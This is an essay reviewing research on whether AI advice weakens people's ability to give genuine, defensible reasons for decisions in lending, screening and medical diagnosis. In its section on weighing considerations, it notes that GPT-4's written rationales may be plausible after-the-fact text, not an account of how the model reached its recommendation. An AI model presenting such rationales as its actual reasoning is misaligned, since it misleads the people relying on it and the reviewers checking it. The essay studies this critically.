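# Whether AI advice weakens people's ability to give reasons for their decisions

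## What it means to state the grounds for a decision

People who make decisions about others usually have to give their reasons. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial explains why in court. Doctors record the grounds for a diagnosis in the patient's notes, lenders tell refused applicants what counted against them, and a recruiter may have to explain to a tribunal why one candidate got an interview and another did not. More and more of these people now work with an algorithm's output, such as a risk score or a suggested diagnosis, but they still make the final decision and have to account for it. Whether the algorithm makes them worse at giving reasons depends partly on the algorithm, and at least as much on what giving a reason involves and how good people were at it before.

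Suppose a self-employed decorator applies to a bank for a $20,000 loan. The bank's software rates his application at 540, while most successful applicants score above 640. A loan officer looks through the file and refuses the loan. She types "Income varies too much from month to month to support the repayments" in the box for grounds.

That sentence is her stated reason, which means whatever a person says or writes to support a decision. Her operative reason is the consideration that actually led to her decision. The two may be the same. But suppose she would have approved the same file, with the same irregular income, had the score been 700. Then the score led to her decision, and she either found the irregular income afterwards or noticed it at the time but would have accepted it. She may still sincerely believe that the income decided it. The reason may also be a good one, since the decorator's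 income does vary and a cautious lender could refuse him on that ground alone. A good reason that is not the person's own is a different problem from a vague or mistaken reason, though the two are easily confused.

AI advice is any AI output given to a person who keeps the final decision, and it comes in four kinds. The officer might get only a score, such as the 540; a recommendation to decline; a recommendation with an explanation, such as "decline, because of irregular income and high card balances"; or a drafted refusal letter that needs only her signature. She has to find all the grounds herself if she gets only a score, but she can sign the letter without finding any, or even deciding whether she agrees with it.

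People want different things from a stated reason, and four tests keep them apart:

1. Is the reason specific to the case? "Insufficient creditworthiness" would fit any refused applicant. The sentence about monthly income would not.
2. Does it match the operative reason? Nobody can settle this by reading the sentence. Someone has to change the suspected cause, in this case the score, and see whether the decision changes with it.
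3. Does it survive questioning? The decorator might point out that his savings would cover eight months of repayments. An officer with a grip on her reason can answer him, or can admit that he has a point.
4. Can she produce it without the AI? Take away the score and the draft, give her a similar file, and see what she writes. How well a person decides or explains with the AI switched off is her unaided performance.

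An officer can pass one of these and fail another. If she signs the drafted letter, her reason may be specific, but she may have nothing to say about the savings. If she writes "I followed the score", she has told the truth about what moved her but told the decorator nothing about his case. Or she might read the software's explanation, check the bank statements, find that the swings in income are real, and refuse because of them. Her reason is then specific, operative and defensible, though she might never have spotted the pattern by herself. That doesn't matter if the bank only wants correct refusals on true grounds, but it may matter quite a lot if the bank wants someone who would notice when the software goes wrong.

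An experienced decision-maker who has never used scoring software could refuse the decorator because she dislikes his manner, then fluently justify the refusal from his bank statements. Only the matching test would reveal that her stated reason was not her real one, and AI played no part in the decision.

### Why institutions ask for reasons

In "Giving Reasons", a much-cited 1995 article in the *Stanford Law Review*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. "I refuse because your income varies by more than half from month to month" applies to the decorator and to every other applicant whose income varies that much. Whoever gives that reason commits herself to deciding the next such case the same way. She can depart from it for good cause, but she must then explain the difference.

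Sherwin, discussing Schauer's work on judges in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, points out that modern judges openly admit to making law for future cases when they explain their decisions. Some announce an explicit rule, and others state a principle from which later outcomes follow.

The commitment holds regardless of what moved the officer. If the score moved her but she wrote down the income, the bank is still committed to a rule about income, and it would be just as committed if she had signed the letter without reading it. A vague reason creates no such commitment. Schauer's argument therefore strongly supports giving specific reasons, but gives little support to the demand that a reason match what moved the person.

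US administrative law partly meets that second demand. In 1981 the federal road safety agency scrapped a requirement that new cars carry airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that the agency had acted arbitrarily, because it had not adequately explained the change. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) quotes the case's requirement that an agency articulate a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The Court also refused to accept justifications that lawyers supplied afterwards. A reason recorded at the time of the decision is more likely to be the one that moved the agency, though it may still not be.

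Pasquale, a law professor, reads the word "articulate" as a sign that the standard requires thought as well as rationales. One verb is weak support for that reading, although Australian case law does explicitly require ministers to consider a case personally. He also accepts that some decisions need hardly any reasons. For a driver filmed running a red light, a bare description of what happened is enough, and a computer can process an online fishing licence application as long as the applicant can appeal to a person. He thinks such cases are fairly rare, and that most administrative action needs a rationale when it is taken.

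People need stated grounds for different purposes. A refused applicant needs something definite to contest, and the next applicant needs a rule that will apply to him too. A supervisor looking for prejudice needs to know what really influenced the officer, and stated grounds can help with that only if people are able to report what influenced them.

### How well people explain themselves without AI

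*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people often cannot identify what caused their choices, a claim researchers have disputed ever since. In its most famous demonstration, researchers posing as consumer surveyors asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and then asked why. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it.

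Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a decision by judging what would plausibly cause it, not by remembering how they made it. For example, knit and sheerness seem like plausible reasons for liking a pair of stockings, but its position on a table does not. These explanations are correct only when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. Nisbett and Wilson also predicted that explanations would become more stereotyped the longer people waited to give them. If so, the delay could affect anyone who writes up a day's cases in the evening.

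The stocking study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, objected that position may not have been anyone's reason for choosing. Suppose shoppers work from left to right and take the next pair whenever it is as good as the last. They will end up with the right-most pair without caring where it lies, so asking them about position is asking about the wrong thing. A philosopher commenting on Newell and Shanks in the same journal added that identical stockings offer no good reason to prefer any of them, so any reason people give will be wrong. The commentator suggested that drawing general lessons from this is like judging colour vision in dim light, but also raised a problem for Newell and Shanks's explanation, which is that nobody reported the left-to-right rule either. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical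 article, argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection.

Sher and Winkielman (2014) do not accept the wider rebuttal. They agree that evidence for unconscious influence is only as good as the measure of awareness behind it, but they think Newell and Shanks understate how much evidence there is.

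Nisbett and Wilson also describe a less famous experiment that matters more for the professions, because it used a file full of possible reasons. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a long application for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her later. Readers then judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and said how much each detail had influenced each judgment. Because the details varied between readers, the experimenters could compare each detail's reported influence with its actual effect.

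The readers' reports were very accurate for intelligence, correlating .94 with the true effects, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is none. They were inaccurate for the other judgments, with correlations of −.31 for liking, .14 for sympathy and .11 for flexibility. Bellows and Nisbett also asked a separate group, who had never seen the file, to guess how such details would affect such judgments. These observers were about as accurate as the readers on each judgment (.98 for intelligence). Both groups seem to have drawn on their culture's clear ideas about what ought to bear on intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter standard, under which a person shows real awareness of her reasons only if she reports them better than an outsider could guess them.

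People also credit causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a film while a power saw ran in the hall. The noise had no detectable effect on the students' ratings of the film, yet 55% said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Nisbett and Wilson also recount a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The hard solution was to swing one cord like a pendulum, and Maier hinted at this by setting a cord in motion as if by accident. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Some had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint Maier had shown to be no help. All of them credited the twirling weight and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

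Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. They also say that their studies cannot show that people are never accurate.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides much better evidence on that point. Americans made 100 choices between pairs of options, either homes to rent or films. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as size or the amount of traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used certain shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights by fitting models to the choices. They analysed data from 1,144 people across five studies, including the observers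 described below.

Reported and estimated weights had average correlations of .80 and .86 in the two home studies, and .57 for films. Around half of the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding those people, the home correlations were still .75 and .82. Describing the method of choice was harder. Between 35% and 47% of people got it fully right, compared with one in six expected by chance.

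Then Morris and colleagues applied the observer standard by showing new participants all of one person's choices and paying them for accuracy in working out how that person had decided. These observers did clearly worse than the people who had made the choices. A panel of 147 decision scientists had guessed on average that the correlation for homes would be .44, which was too low, so the profession had become too pessimistic.

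It is unclear how far this carries over to a courtroom or a clinic. The choices were repeated and carried low stakes, and the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. A table of attributes looks a bit like a credit file but not like a bail hearing. Accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal traits that Morris and colleagues measured explained the differences. Castañeda, Mindel and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision*, say that committees in faculty hiring and graduate admissions commonly discover a gap between their written criteria and what excites them about actual candidates. They take this from earlier literature and did not measure it, but it sounds closer to professional life than a choice between two rental listings.

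### Fluent reasons for choices nobody made

Nisbett and Wilson relied mostly on comparisons between groups, which seldom show that a particular person's reason is false. Morris and colleagues scored each person separately, but against weights that a model had estimated from that person's choices. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to identify false reasons more directly. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter then handed over a photograph and asked people why they had chosen it. On three of these trials he used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, so they were asked to explain a choice they had not made.

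Participants immediately noticed that the faces had been swapped in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including swaps they claimed in later interviews to have noticed, the figure was at most 26%. In the other trials, they gave reasons for choosing the face they had been handed. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. A few cited features of the face they had originally chosen, such as a smile when the person in the photo they were holding was not smiling.

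Johansson and colleagues had independent raters score the explanations without knowing which were for real choices and which were for swapped ones. The two kinds were equally specific, emotional and confident. In terms of the four tests, a reason can be specific and sincerely held even when it could not match what moved the person, and someone reading the written record could not tell.

Two things limit what we can conclude from this. The explanations were very short, averaging 33 characters for real choices and 38 for swapped ones, so there was little text in which a difference could have shown up. Choosing which of two strangers has the nicer face also has few consequences. The effect is not limited to faces, though. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, swapped jams and teas after people had chosen between them, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps.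 Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

### When explaining changes the choice

Having to explain a decision can also change it. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of trained experts. Half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about an unrelated topic. Students who had not analysed their reasons agreed with the experts fairly well, with a correlation of .55, but the correlation for those who had was .11, which is close to no agreement. In a second study, with 243 students choosing college courses, those who analysed their reasons also moved away from expert opinion.

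Wilson and Schooler suggest that analyzing reasons draws people's attention to criteria that are not the best ones. For example, people can easily write that a jam is chunky, and once they have, they start to consider chunkiness when judging it. In later work, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) grant that a change of attitude after thinking about reasons does not prove harm, and that the new attitude might be better informed. They still expect harm in some cases because they assume that people often form satisfactory preferences without being asked to analyze their reasons.

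Newell and Shanks also object to the jam study in the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have remembered them poorly. Five participants in an early version explained each jam straight after tasting it and agreed with the experts more closely, though five people are too few to settle the question. People without a taster's vocabulary may also find taste unusually hard to put into words.

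The students' written reasons fitted their own ratings very closely. This may be because they wanted to look consistent. If not, they pass the matching test, because they acted on the reasons they had written down, but doing so made their judgments worse. A person can therefore state the actual reason for a decision and still decide badly. We also can't assume that professionals always decide better when they have to explain themselves, which matters when someone proposes letting software do the explaining.

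The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer a theory in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that makes most of this unsurprising. They argue that the ability to produce reasons serves mainly to help people justify themselves and persuade others, rather than discover the truth on their own. People therefore judge their own reasons less strictly than other people's, and they reason best when someone argues back. The psychologists Roy Baumeister, Kathleen Vohs and E. J. Masicampo reach a similar view by another route in their commentary on Newell and Shanks, proposing that "conscious thinking is for talking". If something like this is right, the test of questioning deserves more weight than it usually gets, because a reason that began as a convenient justification might still become a decent one if somebody challenges it.

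### What a loss has to be measured against

To show that AI advice weakens people's ability to give reasons, a study has to give the same files to people with and without the advice, ask both groups for their reasons in the same way, and compare their answers. If loan officers who see an AI score cite income when the score actually determined their decision, that alone would not show that the score did any harm. Officers without a score might also cite income when the applicant's manner determined theirs.

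How well people give reasons without AI depends on the test. Their stated reasons match the ones that drove their decisions poorly in some tasks and rather well in others, so how much AI advice could weaken that match depends on the task. People easily supply specific details even when defending a choice they never made, so a detailed note is weak evidence of anything. Experiments on choices of stockings, faces and jam offer almost no baseline for how well people defend their reasons in an argument, or explain a similar case after months of working with a machine, so a study of AI advice has to establish its own.

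AI advice is also an unusually easy influence for researchers to detect. An experimenter can reverse the recommendation on the same file, much as Johansson and colleagues swapped the photographs, and watch the decision follow it while the stated reason never mentions it. Experimenters can't change a loan officer's mood, or her memory of the last decorator who defaulted, nearly as cleanly. Studies will therefore tend to find more mismatched reasons among people who use AI, partly because mismatches are easier to detect there.

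## How advice changes the thinking that produces reasons

Before the loan officer with the decorator's file can type a reason, she has to work out what the question is, collect the relevant facts, decide how much each of them matters, and settle on an answer. Then she has to put her grounds into words. People rarely take these steps in strict order, and an experienced officer may do most of them at once. Separating them is still useful because AI advice can come in at any step, and which work it saves her depends on the step. She has already done most of the thinking if the score of 540 appears after she has read the file and made up her mind, but she may do none of it if a drafted refusal arrives with the file.

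### Framing the question

Suppose the software opens each file with a list of things to check: income, card balances and existing debts. The officer will probably look at all three, but she may not think to ask about savings, which the list leaves out.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 Americans to plan four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment day, and offered them a plan written by GPT-4 for each. The researchers had deleted one key step from each GPT-4 plan. They warned participants that such systems make mistakes, and promised $10 for the most complete plan for each event. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans than people who didn't, but they failed to check the AI's plan thoroughly and missed key information.

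These people had chosen to ask for help, so they may have been less careful planners to begin with. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people got advice. Those who got it became more confident in both the AI and their own planning.

In the camping-trip task, the advice made people's answers more detailed but not more complete. Planning a trip is different from giving a reason for a decision, but the result is relevant to the test of whether a stated reason is specific. A refusal that describes the decorator's income and card balances at length would easily pass that test, but could still leave out the savings that might have changed the outcome.

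### Gathering the evidence

With an AI summary, the officer can also skip reading the bank statements. In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) studied how having a chatbot do the reading affects people's justifications. They asked 91 students at a German university to advise a fictitious friend, Paul, on whether to use sunscreen containing mineral nanoparticles. The students researched the question for 20 minutes, 47 with Google and 44 with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They then wrote a recommendation and their reasons for it, without notes or either tool.

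The researchers counted how many of seven relevant points each student mentioned, such as the risk of inhaling particles from sprays. Students who had used Google averaged 1.87 points, and students who had used ChatGPT averaged 1.20. Comparing only the students' recommendations would have missed this difference in their reasons, because the recommendations did not differ significantly between the groups. The sunscreen was favoured by 28 of the 44 ChatGPT users and 24 of the 47 Google users.

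Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to testing whether people can produce a reason without the AI, but its measure is rough. Counting points rewards breadth, so a student with one decisive argument scored 1, while a student who wrote both that the known risks are low and that they are uncertain could score 2. Nobody challenged the students on what they had written. Stadler and colleagues also compared two kinds of help, with no group that worked without any tool.

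The researchers suspect that ChatGPT made the task too easy. Its users reported less mental effort, including less effort connecting pieces of information, and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in justifications. But this analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not vary effort directly. The gap might instead have arisen because ChatGPT gave its users fewer of the seven points.

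Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, compared learning from ordinary search results with learning from summaries by a large language model, the kind of system that runs ChatGPT. In seven experiments with 10,462 participants, they found evidence that summaries leave people with shallower knowledge even when the core facts are the same. They think this happens because people who read a summary don't have to find and combine the sources themselves.

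Participants also wrote advice based on what they had learned. Melumad and Yun showed this advice to 1,501 people who did not know how the writers had done their research. These readers found advice from writers who had used a language model less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. Ratings of informativeness are at best an indirect measure of whether the advice was specific. PsyPost, a psychology news site, points out that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, and that people with a personal stake in it might have worked harder.

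A fact can be more useful to a professional if she found it herself. A loan officer who has read a year of a decorator's bank statements knows that his income varies and which months were bad. If he tells her that decorators never have much work in January, she can check that against what she remembers. An officer who has read only the words "irregular income" can't check his claim, so she has to either accept it or ignore it.

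### Weighing the considerations

The officer now has some facts for the loan and some against it. An AI explanation gives her something to check, but it also gives her a decision that already comes with a respectable reason, so she may not weigh the facts herself.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this on real applications to MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. In the study, 228 people screened a total of 48 proposals on health equity. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no recommendation, a bare pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or a recommendation with a written rationale. Over 3,002 decisions, screeners who saw recommendations were 19% more likely to agree with the AI, especially when it rejected a proposal. They also made better decisions than unaided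 screeners, but adding a rationale to the recommendation brought no further improvement.

An earlier draft, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, reports that screeners who saw no recommendation made the same decision as the AI 54% of the time. This rose to 73% with a bare recommendation and 75% with a rationale, so most of the effect came from the recommendation alone. But when the AI rejected a proposal on a subjective criterion, such as whether it was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often if it gave a rationale. On factual criteria, such as whether a prototype existed, the rationale made no difference. Experts and non-experts responded in the same way.

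A screener can look for a prototype in the application, but no line in it will settle whether the proposal is good enough. MIT Solve uses human screeners partly for that judgment, yet they relied on the AI's written rationale most when making it. In the Foster School of Business interview *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Boussioux calls this a "human oversight paradox", since explanations are supposed to help people check the AI.

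GPT-4's rationales may not have described how it arrived at its recommendations. Lane and colleagues treat them as plausible text that fits the model's output, not as insight into how it works. A screener who repeated one might therefore give a reason that explained neither her own decision nor the AI's recommendation.

The experiment doesn't show how often that happened. Screeners who rejected a proposal selected the criterion it had failed, but they did not write out their reasons. The matching test requires knowing both what influenced a decision and what people would have said about it, and Lane and colleagues measured the first but hardly any of the second. Their comparison is also weaker because even the screeners without recommendations could open an AI-written summary of each proposal. Some screeners apparently did use the rationales to check the AI. When it rejected a proposal on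 factual grounds, screeners who clicked around the application more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had a rationale to read, though they may have clicked more because they already disagreed.

The rationales might have worked because GPT-4 writes persuasively. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were. Their 320 participants read short profiles and predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. All of them saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also got an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

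People followed the AI significantly more often when they got the neutral explanation than when they got only the prediction. Stronger language did not increase this further, and the most extreme explanations seem to have put some people off. Accuracy was about the same in all four groups because much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions, although that explanation comes from an exploratory analysis. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, so they had plenty of chances to notice that the explanations were unreliable. A loan officer, by contrast, may wait years to find out whether a loan goes bad, and she never finds out whether the applicants she refused would have repaid.

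Marusich and colleagues also collected decisions but not reasons. They found that even a plain explanation from the AI makes people follow the AI more, including when the AI is wrong.

### Deciding whether there is enough to go on

Sometimes the file doesn't support a decision either way. The officer can then ask for another six months of statements, or pass the case to a colleague. But first she has to notice that she doesn't know, which is harder when an answer is already on the screen.

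Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, got wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the AI declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%.

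In three further experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, rule stated once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
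| AI on request, reminder at each question | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer always displayed, reminder at each question | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up correct answers they would have reached without it. This is unusual, because people normally give other people's advice too little weight and move only about a third of the way towards it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants without AI rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100, and those with AI rated it at 75.9.

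Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline more often, but that the effect would be smaller when AI was available. The second prediction was wrong. With reminders, payment raised the rate of declining by about six percentage points among people with AI, though they still declined far less often than people without it. Payment also made people consult the AI less when they had the choice, and their accuracy improved in all three experiments. The researchers conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their capacity to do so. This is fairly encouraging, since a payment of ten cents restored some of that judgment.

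The researchers also argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Under the payment rule, it is worth answering whenever you think you are more likely to be right than wrong, and paid participants with AI put their confidence at 73.5. Given what they believed, they were right to answer, and their mistake was believing the AI. People who decline less often because they have a good source are not doing anything wrong, so it matters a lot how people behave with an AI that is usually correct, which Marcoccia and colleagues say remains untested.

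Someone who copies the colour of a film uniform from a chatbot has only one ground for her answer, that the chatbot gave it. An officer whose only ground is the score must either tell the applicant so or invent a reason, and the people in Johansson and Hall's card-trick experiment invented reasons easily. Marcoccia and colleagues never asked participants why they gave their answers, so their experiments don't apply any of the four tests, but they show how easily people can decide before they have any grounds to test. Some decision systems ask for the person's own view before showing the advice, partly to prevent this.

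The extra confidence could make matters worse, because an officer who feels sure she could explain a refusal has little motive to check whether she can. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Fisher, Goddu and Keil in which people who had searched the internet overrated how well they could explain things.

### Explaining the decision afterwards

The decorator calls a week later and asks why the bank turned him down. The officer's answer now depends on what she thought at the time and how much of it she remembers.

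People usually cite Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, on this question. In three sessions, 54 people wrote short essays while electrodes on their scalps recorded brain activity. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tool. The researchers then interviewed them about their essays. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had difficulty quoting from the essay they had finished minutes before, and none quoted it correctly. By the third session, six still could not quote correctly. The other two groups had little trouble. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions.

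In a fourth session, 18 participants returned and swapped conditions. The former ChatGPT users, now writing alone, still showed weaker connectivity, and Kosmyna and colleagues called this lasting effect "cognitive debt". The term has spread beyond research on essay writing. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes researchers using it for both a student's declining skills and a software team's fading understanding of its own program.

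Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that a study of this design needed about 159 participants. They also point out that the original paper contradicts itself on the direction of the fourth session's quoting results. Finally, they note that people who used the search engine quoted as well as people with no tool, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any outside help builds up cognitive debt.

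Their most important objection here is that quoting tests memory for wording, and a person can forget her exact sentences but still know what she argued. The quoting result therefore doesn't directly measure performance on any of the four tests. Kosmyna and colleagues also asked participants about their arguments, which would have been much closer to a test of reason-giving, but they never reported the answers. The fourth session is weak evidence about writing without the AI, because participants returned to topics they had already written about and 18 people are too few to support much.

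There is also more than one way to end up unable to quote an essay, and discussions of AI and thinking often run them together. The officer on the telephone could be in any of three positions:

- **She never formed a reason.** She saw 540 and refused. There is nothing for her to remember, and anything she now says about the decorator's income is new.
- **She copied a reason.** The software offered "irregular income" and she pasted it into the box. The reason may be specific and true, and she can read it out to him. But she never compared his income with his savings, so she can't say why the savings weren't enough.
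- **She formed a reason and forgot it.** She did compare the two and decided that eight months of savings would not cover a five-year loan. A week and sixty files later, she has lost the argument.

The officer who forgot her reason was the only one who had formed her own, and a better note would have solved her problem. It would not help the officer who never had a reason, and it might hide the problem by making an invented reason look well documented. The officer who copied her reason needed to examine it before using it, for example by checking it against the statements.

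A researcher could tell these cases apart fairly easily by asking twice. An officer who can defend her decision immediately but not a week later has forgotten her reason. If she can't defend it immediately, she either copied her reason or never had one, and checking the software's text will show whether she copied it. Kosmyna and colleagues' participants failed within minutes, so ordinary forgetting is an unlikely explanation. Their summary of the ChatGPT group's third session describes low effort and mostly copying and pasting. If so, the writers who felt little ownership of their essays were right, and Stanković and colleagues make a similar point.

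The experiments on the earlier steps fall into the same groups. The film questions mostly concern people who answered without forming a reason. Lane and colleagues gave screeners rationales they could copy as their own reasons, though we don't know how many did. The students who advised Paul wrote from memory soon after their research, so most of them had probably never taken in the points they left out.

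A person can also remember a reason well but forget who came up with it. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think up solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then write a sentence about each solution. People did half of each task alone and half with a chatbot. About a week later, the researchers showed them the sentences and asked who had come up with each idea and who had written each sentence.

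| Who had the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correctly remembered who had the idea |
|---|---|---|
| The person | The person | 92.4% |
| The person | The person with AI | 64.0% |
| The person with AI | The person with AI | 79.3% |
| The person with AI | The person | 37.7% |

People who had taken an idea from the chatbot and written it up themselves wrongly claimed the idea as their own in about six cases out of ten, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers. They also overestimated how well they had done. One likely explanation is that they saw only the sentence again and not the original idea, so they recognised their own wording and assumed that the idea was theirs too.

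These ideas about ocean plastic were not grounds for a decision, and nobody had to defend them. But the bank's file would also contain only the officer's sentence. Suppose her manager tells her to put the software's explanations in her own words instead of pasting them, which sounds like good practice. She reads "irregular income", writes "Income varies too much from month to month to support the repayments", and moves on to the next file. If an auditor asks her a week later whether the software gave her that reason, she may well sincerely say no. To find out what influenced her, the auditor would need a record of what was on her screen before she started typing.

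## Doctors who reason through a case with a suggested diagnosis

A hospital doctor's notes usually record what she thinks is wrong with a patient, which findings support or count against that diagnosis, and what she plans to do next. Researchers can therefore ask doctors for their reasons as part of normal practice, and several teams have graded those reasons in randomised trials of AI advice. Because of these trials, there is more direct evidence on reason-giving in medicine than in law, hiring or lending, but the trials don't settle whether the reasons a doctor writes down are her own.

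### Grading the grounds as well as the diagnosis

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, developed a marking scheme, and later trials have used the same scheme or a similar one. They adapted it from structured reflection, an exercise in which doctors consider several reasonable diagnoses and the evidence for and against each. A doctor reads a vignette, a written case with the patient's history, examination and test results. She then fills in a grid with her three most likely diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, her final diagnosis, and up to three next steps, such as further tests.

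Graders give up to 1 point for each plausible diagnosis, up to 2 for the findings in its favour, and up to 2 for the findings against it. The final diagnosis earns 2 points if it is the best one, and 1 if it is only plausible or not specific enough. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same scheme with a total of 19 points, which leaves 2 for the next steps. So 12 of the 19 points depend on the findings, and only 2 on the final diagnosis.

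Suppose a 58-year-old man suddenly becomes breathless nine days after a knee replacement. He has a sharp pain when he breathes in, a slight cough, a mild fever and a swollen calf, but his chest X-ray and heart tracing are normal. The cause is a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs. Dr Ahmed and Dr Novak both list embolism, pneumonia and a heart attack as their three possible diagnoses.

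Dr Ahmed chooses embolism and orders the right scan. The only reasons he writes down are "breathless" for embolism and pneumonia and "chest pain" for a heart attack, and he lists nothing against any of the three. Dr Novak chooses pneumonia because of the fever and cough. She notes that the recent surgery, sudden onset and swollen calf all suggest an embolism, but adds that calves often swell after knee surgery. She records that the clear X-ray counts against pneumonia, and that pain which changes with breathing counts against a heart attack. She orders a test for infection, with a scan to follow if the patient is no better the next day.

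Graders might mark them like this:

| Part of the grid | Points available | Dr Ahmed: right diagnosis, weak grounds | Dr Novak: wrong diagnosis, good grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate diagnoses | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Findings for each | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Findings against each | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Next steps | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 19 | 10 (53%) | 16 (84%) |

Dr Novak scores much higher, although her mistake could kill the patient. Goh and colleagues wanted to measure how doctors reason, so their scheme took no marks off for sound reasoning about a wrong diagnosis. They reported the accuracy of the final diagnosis separately.

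The scheme measures whether a doctor's reasons are specific to the case, which is one of the four tests, and whether they are medically correct. It doesn't show whether the fever actually made Dr Novak think pneumonia was more likely, or how she would answer a colleague who asked about the calf. If she had a chatbot open while she filled in the grid, the scheme also doesn't show what she would have written without the chatbot.

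### What doctors wrote with GPT-4 available

Goh and colleagues ran their trial at the end of 2023. Fifty American doctors, about half of them still training in their specialty, had an hour to work through up to six cases. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The cases came from real patients and had never been made public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers. The graders did not know which doctors had used GPT-4.

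Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 percentage points worse to 8 better. The trial therefore gives no evidence that AI advice made doctors' written reasons worse while they were using it, although it could have missed a small effect in either direction. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

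A doctor who pasted GPT-4's whole answer into the grid should have scored about as well as GPT-4 did alone, which was 92%. Doctors using GPT-4 scored 76%, so either few of them copied its whole answer or they got worse answers from it than the researchers did.

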